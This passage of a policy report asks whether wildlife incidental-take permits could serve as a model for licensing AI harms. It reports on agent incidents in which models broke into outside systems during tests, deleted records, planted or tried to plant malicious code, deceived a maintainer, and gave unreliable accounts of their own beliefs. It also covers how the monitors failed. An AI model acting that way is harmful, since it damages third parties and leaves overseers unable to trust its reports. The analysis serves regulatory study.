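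The dispute, which the courts have not yet decided, is about the third exception. Read literally, it lets an agency do anything that another law already permits, which would leave the section with little effect. Earthjustice expects judges to reject that reading for this reason, but to disagree about what the exception does mean. They may decide that agencies can enforce existing law but cannot withdraw a permit over a change in policy.

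For a wildlife permit, the effect probably depends on where the response is written:

- **In the permit itself.** If a permit requires higher cut-in speeds after the thirtieth bat, the agency is enforcing the permit and not altering it. Steps like these should be the safest.
- **In a regulation.** The duty to consult again comes from a regulation, so the third exception may cover it. But the amendment added "reopen" to the list of restricted actions, which gives a developer an argument against changes that follow from a new consultation.
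- **Nowhere.** If a species declines and the permit has no condition for it, the agency may have to show that the harm is immediate. A population that shrinks by 2 percent a year would seldom qualify.

The Act therefore resembles No Surprises, but it covers federal permits of every kind. It also addresses the 2025 freeze on wind permits. Section 1402 lets developers sue if the government treats their type of project worse than it did over the previous ten years, though the government can defend itself with a lawful reason. Section 1403 appears to set a one-year deadline for decisions that need no detailed environmental review. Earthjustice points out that the section does not define "project", so the deadline could apply far beyond energy. If courts read section 1401 as broadly, it could cover a future federal permit for an AI system. Congress would be wise either to exempt such permits or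 to require regulators to set out every later tightening in the original permit.

### Prosecuting operators without permits

Applicants seek permits partly because operating without one can be expensive. The Justice Department has brought three large criminal cases against wind companies, all under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. The figures come from its announcements of the guilty pleas.

| Company and date | Deaths | Fines, restitution and similar payments |
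|---|---|---|
| Duke Energy Renewables, November 2013 | 14 golden eagles and 149 other birds | $1 million |
| PacifiCorp Energy, December 2014 | 38 golden eagles and 336 other birds | $2.5 million |
| ESI Energy, April 2022 | At least 150 eagles | $8.1 million |

Duke's case was the first criminal conviction of a wind company for killing birds. The deaths occurred at two sites in Wyoming, including Top of the World, where researchers later tested the camera system that stops turbines for eagles. Duke received five years' probation and had to apply for an eagle permit. It also had to follow a plan to prevent deaths, which the department expected to cost about $600,000 a year. PacifiCorp received a similar sentence. Duke paid about $6,100 a bird, and PacifiCorp paid about $6,700.

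ESI, a subsidiary of the power company NextEra, pleaded guilty to three counts over the deaths of nine eagles at sites in Wyoming and New Mexico. It also admitted that at least 150 eagles had died since 2012 at 50 of its 154 wind farms. Prosecutors said the Fish and Wildlife Service had warned the company that some sites would kill eagles. The prosecutors argued that by building anyway and not seeking permits, ESI gained an advantage over competitors that paid to comply. NextEra argued that some collisions are unavoidable accidents and should not be crimes.

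ESI's sentence required it to spend up to $27 million on precautions during five years' probation and to pay $29,623 for each eagle its turbines killed in that period. Like a tax, the payment gives the company a reason to prevent any death it can avoid for less than that sum, but it doesn't limit the number of deaths. The company also pays only for carcasses that are found, so if searchers find one eagle in five, it pays an average of about $6,000 per death.

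The Interior Department changed its position in April 2025 and no longer sees a legal basis for cases like these, though the government can still bring cases under the eagle act. Even before the change, there were only three prosecutions in nine years, in an industry of more than a thousand wind farms. A company could reasonably have decided that a permit cost more than the risk of operating without one.

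### Suits by private groups

The Endangered Species Act lets any person sue to stop a violation after giving 60 days' written notice. The plaintiff cannot collect damages, but a judge can order the activity to stop and make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal costs. The notice gives the operator time to fix the problem, and the government can block a suit by prosecuting the violation itself. The eagle act, the Migratory Bird Treaty Act and the Marine Mammal Protection Act have no provision for such suits, so private groups can usually sue only the agencies, over their decisions.

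Beech Ridge had no permit, but citizens can also sue a permit holder over harm from an activity the permit does not authorise. Volusia County in Florida held a permit covering harm to sea turtles from cars on its beaches. Residents sued over beachfront lights, which lead hatchlings away from the sea. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that the permit did not cover harm from the lights, even though it required the county to take measures to reduce the lighting.

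Regulators can also be sued. In *Strahan v. Coxe* (1997), a campaigner sued Massachusetts for licensing fishing gear that entangled right whales. The appeals court found that the state had probably violated the ban by issuing the licences, even though fishers set the gear. If this reasoning applied to AI, a government that licensed a system could be liable for harm the system caused. That would make regulators more careful and perhaps less willing to license anything.

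### Exemptions by committee

The Endangered Species Act also allows the government to set the limit aside. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, the snail darter. Congress responded by creating the Endangered Species Committee, often called the "God Squad" because it can allow a project that may drive a species to extinction. Its members are six senior federal officials, including the Interior Secretary, and one member for each affected state.

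An exemption needs five votes. The committee must normally find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of protecting the species, and that it matters regionally or nationally. It must also require measures to reduce the harm. These tests are demanding, and the committee refused to exempt the Tennessee dam, which Congress then approved by a separate law. Before 2026 the committee had granted only two exemptions, one for a dam in Wyoming in 1979 and one for some timber sales in Oregon in 1992.

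A different clause requires the committee to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. On 31 March 2026 the committee used this clause to exempt oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made such a finding. A year earlier, the National Marine Fisheries Service had concluded that ships serving the industry were likely to jeopardise the Rice's whale, of which about 50 remain, and proposed measures to avoid this. Conservation groups challenged the exemption in court.

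Officials following the ordinary route must compare the project with its alternatives and explain their choice in public, but under the national security clause one official's finding is enough for an exemption. Governments already treat AI as a security matter, so a law on AI permits would probably include a similar exemption. It could still require exempt operators to count and report the harm they cause, so that someone can later judge whether the exemption was worth that harm.

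## Sorting AI harms by whether they could be licensed this way

Incidental take permits work fairly well for bats at wind farms and hardly at all for birds that hit windows. Both kinds of death are accidental, but a wind farm has one owner, and searchers can estimate how many bats it kills. AI harms differ from one another at least as much. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats misinformation and biased automated decisions as separate problems for legislators. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues see little consensus on which harms regulation should address. A regulator considering permits should therefore assess each kind of harm separately.

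### Nine conditions

Each step of a wildlife permit depends on facts that are easy to overlook until one of them is missing.

| Condition | Step that needs it | Wildlife case where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A stable prohibition | Prohibit | Migratory birds, with five reversals in eight years |
| Harm that is a by-product | Authorise | A rancher who shoots eagles to protect lambs |
| An identifiable operator | Authorise | Cats, which have tens of millions of owners |
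| A countable unit | Predict and limit | Butterflies under a bulldozer |
| Enough events to estimate a rate | Predict and limit | Eagles at a single wind farm |
| A tolerable level | Predict and limit | North Atlantic right whales |
| Measures that work | Reduce and offset | Painted blades, tried on only four turbines |
| A way to detect harm | Count | Porpoises that drop out of a net unseen |
| A bounded worst case | Respond | The Deepwater Horizon oil spill |

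The worst case is bounded if no single event can do damage far beyond the permit's limit. A turbine can kill only the eagles that fly near it, but one blown-out oil well can kill birds along hundreds of miles of coast.

Wildlife regulators can work around some gaps. They limit the acres affected when they cannot count butterflies, pool data from many sites when one site has too few deaths to analyse, and register a whole fishery when there are thousands of small boats. They have no good substitute for a ban on the harm, a way to detect it, or a bounded worst case. Offsets let the eagle programme issue permits even though its limit is zero, but they are not available for harm to people.

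The next table applies the conditions to five kinds of AI harm. The marks are judgments, and the reasons follow.

| Condition | Wrong answers to voters | Biased hiring or lending | Self-harm by minors | Agents that damage systems | One-time catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable prohibition | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| By-product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
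| Identifiable operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Countable unit | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Enough events | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Tolerable level | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Measures that work | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Way to detect harm | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Only afterwards |
| Bounded worst case | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |

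None of the five meets every condition. A fleet of driverless taxis comes closer than any of them.

### Wrong answers to voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. The researchers asked each product common questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote in an October sample contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9 percent, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

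Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for software developers (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit said it had gotten comparable results on the ordinary website.

A regulator can easily measure this harm by asking questions whose answers it knows, as often as it likes and without the company's help. At the October rate, a chatbot that answered a million questions about how to vote would give about 59,000 potentially misleading answers. But the rate depends on what counts as an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) also assessed whether answers were complete. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported that nearly a third of the answers in a September study were incomplete or outdated. A permit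 would have to define an error before anyone could compare the count with a limit.

Even then, wrong answers are only a proxy for lost votes, because nobody knows how many people who read a wrong deadline relied on it. The companies could also meet a limit on wrong answers by refusing to answer. In the October report, the products refused, failed or gave no answer to 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. A permit should therefore count refusals too, or companies might lower their error rates by answering fewer questions from Spanish speakers.

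The missing condition is a legal ban on the harm. Laws against misleading voters generally punish deliberate deception, and in the United States constitutional protection of speech might defeat a law against honest mistakes. A company that can legally give voters a wrong date has no reason to apply for a permit.

### Biased hiring and lending

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle the state Attorney General's claims about its lending software. One claim was that the software gave applicants lower scores if former students of their college often defaulted on loans, and that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones. If so, the lender was trying to predict who would repay, and the unequal effect was a by-product.

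Nobody can usually tell which rejected applicants would have got a loan from a fairer system, but a regulator can estimate how many. Suppose software approves 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of equally qualified Black applicants. Among 1,000 Black applicants, it has refused about 150 who would have been approved at the white approval rate. US employment regulators have used a similar comparison since 1978. Under their "four-fifths rule", they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate, and in this example it is 70 percent.

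Researchers can detect the bias directly by changing one detail in otherwise identical applications. Bowen and colleagues (2024) did this with language models and real mortgage data, and found that Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved as often. Telling the model to avoid bias nearly closed the gap. That is encouraging, but a lender's own software might respond differently than the models in the experiment.

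This is the strongest of the five cases on the practical conditions. Congress wrote the ban on unintentional discrimination in hiring into statute in 1991, so an agency cannot repeal it. Enforcement is less stable, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, and states and private plaintiffs now do most of the work. One plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is suing the software company Workday over age bias in tools that employers use to screen applicants. Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications over the period in dispute. A regulator would have to decide whether Workday or the employer should hold the permit.

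The law already tolerates some unequal effects if they are justified, but it does not set a permitted amount. An employer may keep a test that screens out more women than men if the test is job-related and necessary for the business. Replacing that justification with a permitted amount of discrimination would weaken the law, and many people would find it offensive. A regulator could still borrow the other steps of the permit process by requiring the operator to test its software, publish the ratios and correct them on a schedule.

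### Self-harm by young users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, that August. According to their complaint, the company's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people of all ages each week. The figure mostly measures distress that people bring to the chatbot, so a regulator can't use it to determine how much harm the chatbot adds. In a 2023 government survey, one in five US high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Talking to a chatbot may have helped some of them.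 A laboratory can usually tell whether a turbine killed an eagle, but no examination can establish what a conversation contributed to a death.

The available stand-in for a count of deaths is how the chatbot responds in tests. OpenAI reported that a new version of its model gave acceptable replies in 91 percent of difficult conversations about suicide, up from 77 percent. The company wrote the standard and graded the replies itself, so a regulator would need its own tests. The regulator also wouldn't know how many deaths a 14-point improvement prevents.

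A legislature is unlikely to publish a permitted number of child suicides, and the number would be of little use if nobody could tell which deaths a chatbot caused. The closest wildlife model is the general eagle permit, which sets standard conditions instead of a number of deaths. For a chatbot, the conditions might be a minimum score on the regulator's tests and a duty to report every known death or serious injury. Keeping minors off the service resembles siting a wind farm away from eagles. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in November 2025.

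### Agents that damage other people's systems

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often with internet access. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set seven models a computer security puzzle in 122 runs, having left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI (2026) later confirmed that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

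Other tests did cause harm. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security exercises that should have had no internet access. In one, 15 systems installed a malicious package that a model had published. In another, a model deleted a real company's records. Anthropic (2026) also mentions an agent that was not part of any test and published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer could not at first tell who was running the agent, which is a serious problem for any permit system.

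Most of the agents in the AISI incident ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent. The figure looks like the collision probability in the eagle model, but a regulator couldn't use it the same way:

- The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.
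- AISI tested one puzzle with the safeguards off, and says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.
- The rate changes with each model. When Anthropic recreated its own worst incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

Old data on eagles are still useful because eagles fly much as they did ten years ago. But data about an AI model may be out of date within months, so the permit would need a new prediction for each version.

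Detection is possible because agents leave detailed logs, but somebody has to read them. The behaviour at AISI began on 25 July, and staff noticed it on 28 July, when a general security system flagged unusual traffic. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test records missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found in August. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

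Monitoring during the run could also prevent harm, and Anthropic reports that its new monitors reliably block this behaviour. It also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. The worst-case harm also has no clear limit. Malicious code in a widely used software project can reach thousands of companies before anyone notices, and in several of the AISI cases only an alert person stopped the attack.

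### A catastrophe that happens once

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so the nearest example comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the outage cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike had sent out updates for years without anything comparable, so a forecast based on its record would have badly underestimated the harm.

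A clean record reveals little about the risk of rare events. Thirty years without an incident shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk is below about 10 percent a year. Eagle surveys can correct the collision model's starting assumption, but for a one-time catastrophe there is nothing to survey, so the prediction is just the starting assumption. Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5 percent, but many were far higher or lower, and no data exist to show who is right.

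Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, gives a further reason in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). New abilities in AI systems have often appeared suddenly, so a long record with one system may not apply to the next. Kolt argues that regulators should give more weight to worst-case outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. An average can hide these outcomes. An activity that kills ten people every year and one with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing a million both average ten deaths a year, but only the first gives a regulator time to learn and respond. A hard cap, like Hawaii's on turtles, works only for the first kind of activity.

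Under the Endangered Species Act, the Services must refuse a permit that would jeopardize a species' continued existence. A regulator could apply the same rule to AI systems that might cause mass death, but like the Services, it would have to decide how much added risk is too much. Depending on where it set that threshold, the rule might stop every powerful system or none. Regulators could instead limit near misses, such as an AI agent's attempts to get past its restrictions. But nobody has measured how near misses relate to catastrophes, so a low count would be weak evidence of safety.

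### What "incidental" means when a system chooses its means

Whether take counts as incidental under a wildlife permit depends on what the operator is trying to do, since a turbine has no aims of its own.

AI agents make the question harder. The agent in the AISI incident had the harmless goal of solving a puzzle, and its operator did not want it to attack anyone. But the agent tried to deceive a software maintainer because that might help it finish, whereas killing an eagle does not help a turbine generate electricity.

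A good argument for calling this harm incidental is that, in law, only people and companies have purposes. A company that runs an agent to fix software has a lawful purpose and would prefer that the agent not harm strangers. Wildlife permits already cover equipment that catches the wrong animal. Maine, for example, holds one for protected lynx caught in traps set for other species.

The operator's purpose is also easier to prove than the system's. In July 2026 Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly,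 that real people would be harmed. A rule that depended on the system's intentions would lead to this kind of dispute after every incident.

The opposing argument starts with a rancher who shoots an eagle to protect lambs. Raising sheep is lawful, but the Fish and Wildlife Service does not treat the killing as incidental. It has a separate permit for eagles that attack livestock. Likewise, if an employee breaks into a competitor's computer to finish a project, the employer cannot call the break-in a side effect. An AI agent that acts for a company, with some freedom to choose how, is more like an employee than a trap. Breaking into a computer is also a crime in itself, so it is hard to call it part of an "otherwise lawful" activity.

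Another, more practical objection is that some AI agents may find a new harmful route when an operator blocks one, so a precaution that worked last year may not reduce the total harm. AISI reported that its agent kept searching for a way through when the task was difficult. Bats, by contrast, collide with turbines at a fairly steady rate, and a higher cut-in speed doesn't cause them to look for another way into the blades.

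The second argument seems stronger, at least for deciding what a permit should allow. Regulators can keep the advantages of the first by judging the system's actions rather than its intentions. The ban would cover all damage to third parties, whoever or whatever chose it. The permit would allow only damage that did not help the system complete its task. It would cover an agent that overloads a stranger's website with too many requests, but not one that uses a stranger's stolen password. In both cases, the operator would have to report the harm.

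This rule would still leave hard cases. One of Anthropic's models attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. The allowance would not cover the attack because it was a means to the goal, although it looks much like the lynx in the trap. The operator's knowledge would also matter. The European test treats harm as deliberate if the person accepted the possibility, so a company that ran Mythos 5 with the settings AISI used would now find it hard to call an attack an accident.

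### Earlier comparisons with wildlife law

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to license AI harms on the model of the incidental take permit. The comparison is original to this report, so critics have not had a chance to test it.

The closest related work draws on a different part of wildlife law. *Python Hunting*, a 2025 law review article by Stone and Stone, compares abandoned AI-controlled machines with the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released into the Florida Everglades. It focuses on robots, such as delivery machines, that keep running after their owners abandon them. It cites two earlier essays, by Sean McDonald (2024) and Martin Börjesson (2025), that describe AI as an invasive species.

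Florida divides wild animals into three classes. Nobody may keep animals in the most dangerous class as pets. The second class requires a permit that costs $140 a year, and the third generally requires a free permit. The state also pays approved hunters by the hour to remove pythons, plus $50 for a snake over four feet long, more for each extra foot, and $200 for an active nest. Stone and Stone propose adapting much of this to AI, with licences for developers and owners of high-risk systems, tags on individual machines, off switches, criminal penalties for release, and bounties for removing abandoned machines.

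Florida's python laws control who may possess a dangerous animal, whereas an incidental take permit limits how much a useful activity may harm wildlife. The laws therefore neither limit how many native animals pythons may eat nor require owners to count those eaten. They also have a poor record, since Stone and Stone concede that Florida seems to be losing to the pythons.

Their best idea is to use regulation to collect the money for bounties and repairs in advance, for cases where harm continues when nobody is left to hold responsible. The funding requirement for section 10 permits is a similar safeguard. A permit for AI agents could require a deposit large enough to pay for finding and shutting down the agents if the operator goes out of business.

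## What present AI law already does at each step

No AI law in force in December 2026 covers all six steps of an incidental take permit. The closest match is a set of agreements under which Utah lets named companies use AI to prescribe drugs. The larger laws cover some of the steps, mainly reporting.

| Rule | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and users of software for hiring, credit, policing and similar decisions, and of AI in regulated products | Starts December 2027, or August 2028 for products |
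| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Makers of the models behind chatbots, with extra duties for the largest | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Due to start in January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Voluntary |
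| Utah's AI agreements | One named company at a time | In force, for 12 months each |

The EU has delayed its rules for most high-risk AI systems, the part of its AI law that most resembles wildlife permitting. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation gave these systems 16 more months but left in place the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only postponed those demands. Until 2028, regulators elsewhere will have little evidence of how the high-risk rules work.

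### Few bans cover accidents

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned a few practices, and two of the bans can cover unintended harm. A company may not use manipulative techniques, or exploit someone's age or disability, "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The 2026 amendments also expanded restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Companies cannot apply for a permit to do any of these things.

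For most other harm, the Act regulates how a company builds and monitors its system. If a company complies and the system still injures someone, the injury itself does not breach the Act. The company therefore avoids fines, but its compliance does not protect it from lawsuits over the injury. Wildlife law instead prohibits the death itself, then excuses operators who meet certain conditions.

Colorado came closer to banning unintended harm in 2024, with a law requiring developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by algorithms. The state then delayed the law until at least June 2026, according to *Mapping AI Policy*.

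### Authorisation by the company, or by phone call

Under the EU AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems will authorise themselves. They check their system against the Act, sign a declaration that it complies and register it in a public database. An outside body must be involved for some systems, such as AI in medical devices that already need an inspection. Much like the general eagle permit, this approach reaches many operators cheaply but depends on honest self-assessment. An operator takes on the developer's duties if it rebrands another company's system, modifies it substantially or turns it to a high-risk use, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

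The United States has no federal statute that licenses AI models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. He disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this is licensing in practice.

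The argument is persuasive about release dates, because a company that has seen a competitor's models withdrawn will want the government's agreement before it launches. But a licence normally has published criteria and protects holders who meet them. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework operates. Developers therefore cannot tell what level of risk would lead to a refusal, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. Wind companies were in a similar position during the 2025 freeze on eagle permits.

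### "Acceptable" risk without a number

The AI Act's rules on risk management correspond to predicting and limiting take. The developer of a high-risk system must:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
2. estimate them;
3. reduce them as far as technically feasible;
4. test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

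The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable", and the developer makes the judgement. If software for sorting emergency patients overlooks one urgent case in 1,000, the developer could set its threshold at one in 500 and judge the risk acceptable. Authorities can ask to see the file, but the public has no right to it. The jeopardy standard for wildlife permits has no numerical threshold either, but a government agency makes that decision and explains it in a written opinion that others can challenge in court.

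The Act's drafters had good reason to leave the number out, since no single figure could suit both exam-marking software and surgical robots. They expected technical standards to supply the detail, and slow progress on those standards was a main reason for the delay.

For the largest general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with chemical weapons or loss of control over the model. The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories define risk tiers in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the current model's abilities. They then decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead if it isn't.

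These tiers stand in for harm, as acres stand in for butterflies. A tier might be defined by the ability to guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon. Tiers meet the most important test for a stand-in, because a new model can cross the threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds they set themselves. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. The law's weakness is that no agency can reject the framework, as if a wind company had to write and follow a conservation plan but didn't need it approved.

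California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These figures set the size of harm at which the law starts to apply, not how much harm California tolerates.

None of these laws requires an offset. The EU's duty to reduce risk as far as "technically feasible" is stricter on paper than the "practicable" standard in wildlife law, because it does not mention cost.

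### Counting incidents

Lawmakers have put the most detail into reporting.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious security breach, such as theft of a model | 5 days |
| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
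| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| Utah's acne pilot | A severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure | 24 hours |

EU law defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The duty to report these incidents will have little effect for high-risk systems until the delayed rules for those systems start.

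The European definition of a serious incident requires harm that has already happened. It would probably exclude the malicious code that an agent tried to plant during the UK AI Security Institute's test, because a maintainer rejected the code. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the attempt either. That law covers catastrophes, stolen models, models that escape control and injure someone, and models that deceive their own developer outside a test, but this agent deceived a stranger during a test. Leaving out near misses is a serious gap because they are the most useful data on rare disasters.

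The definition also suits single events better than patterns of harm. A lender's software can discriminate against Black applicants without any single refusal looking like an incident. An essay in Tech Policy Press, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026), objects that the Commission's draft guidance assumes one system causes one harm, and so misses harm that arises when several companies' agents interact. The developer must also judge whether its system probably caused the harm, which is hardest in cases like a suicide after months of conversation with it.

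There are no good data yet on AI incident reporting, and California's first public summary is due in 2027. In medicine, a review of 37 studies found that a median of 94 percent of drug side effects went unreported (Hazell and Shakir 2006). If AI incidents went unreported as often, the detection probability would be 0.06, about the same as for bat carcasses when people search without dogs. Most of the studies in the review concerned voluntary reports by doctors, so a legal duty on companies might lead to more reporting.

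New York City's experience suggests that a legal duty is not enough on its own. Since 2023, employers there have had to publish bias audits of some automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, so nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found 17 potential problems at the same companies.

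Aviation has done better by protecting people who report. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which now receives about 100,000 a year. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Lawmakers who want reports of AI near misses could copy this, particularly since wind companies' experience suggests that penalising honest reports discourages operators from looking for problems.

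### Stopping a system

European authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They can act even against a system that meets every requirement, if it still presents a risk. The company therefore bears the cost of a wrong forecast, which is the opposite of the No Surprises promise.

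No number of incidents automatically shuts down a system in Europe, and SB 53 gives California no power to stop a model. New York's legislature originally voted to prohibit releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The federal government quickly stopped two models in June 2026, but officials used their own judgment rather than a threshold set in advance.

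### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency responsible for the rule also signs the agreement. In the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises to "forgo any enforcement action" over AI-renewed prescriptions while the company keeps to the terms. Like an incidental take permit, this arrangement combines a ban, a named holder, and protection that depends on conditions.

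Doctronic may renew only prescriptions that a clinician has already written. On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. The system uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions to choose from a short list of pre-approved, low-risk drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the system must turn away or refer minors, pregnant or breastfeeding patients and people with severe acne.

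Supervision in the Utah pilot loosens in three stages, though ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the state's account differ on the details.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah's AI office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription, for 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes alone, with daily review afterwards, for 500 patients | The AI prescribes alone, with weekly review afterwards |
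| 3 | Physicians review a sample each week | Physicians review at least 10 percent each month |

To leave the first stage, the company must show that physicians agree with at least 95 percent of the AI's decisions over hundreds of cases, and that the AI has never missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient. This is the closest any of these rules comes to setting a number of tolerated errors. But disagreement does not necessarily mean harm, since two good doctors may choose different creams, and a doctor may also approve a mistake.

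The number of cases matters too. Nolla reported that clinicians had agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's earlier recommendations, which is just above the threshold. If physicians agreed with a weaker system only 93 percent of the time, it would still pass a test on 100 prescriptions about three times in ten, but a test on 500 only about one time in 20. Rare reactions are harder to catch, and one that affected one patient in 300 would have a 19 percent chance of not appearing among the first 500 patients.

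A severe adverse event automatically pauses autonomous prescribing by the AI and restores physician approval for every prescription. This is similar to a hard cap of one, except that patients can still get treatment while regulators investigate. It is the best-designed response in current AI law, but it works only if somebody notices the event. If the AI made five bad decisions in a month and no patient complained, a 10 percent sample of its decisions would miss all five 59 percent of the time.

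The company must have insurance or enough money to cover claims itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. These rules compensate the injured patient, whereas an offset for an eagle cannot compensate the eagle that was harmed.

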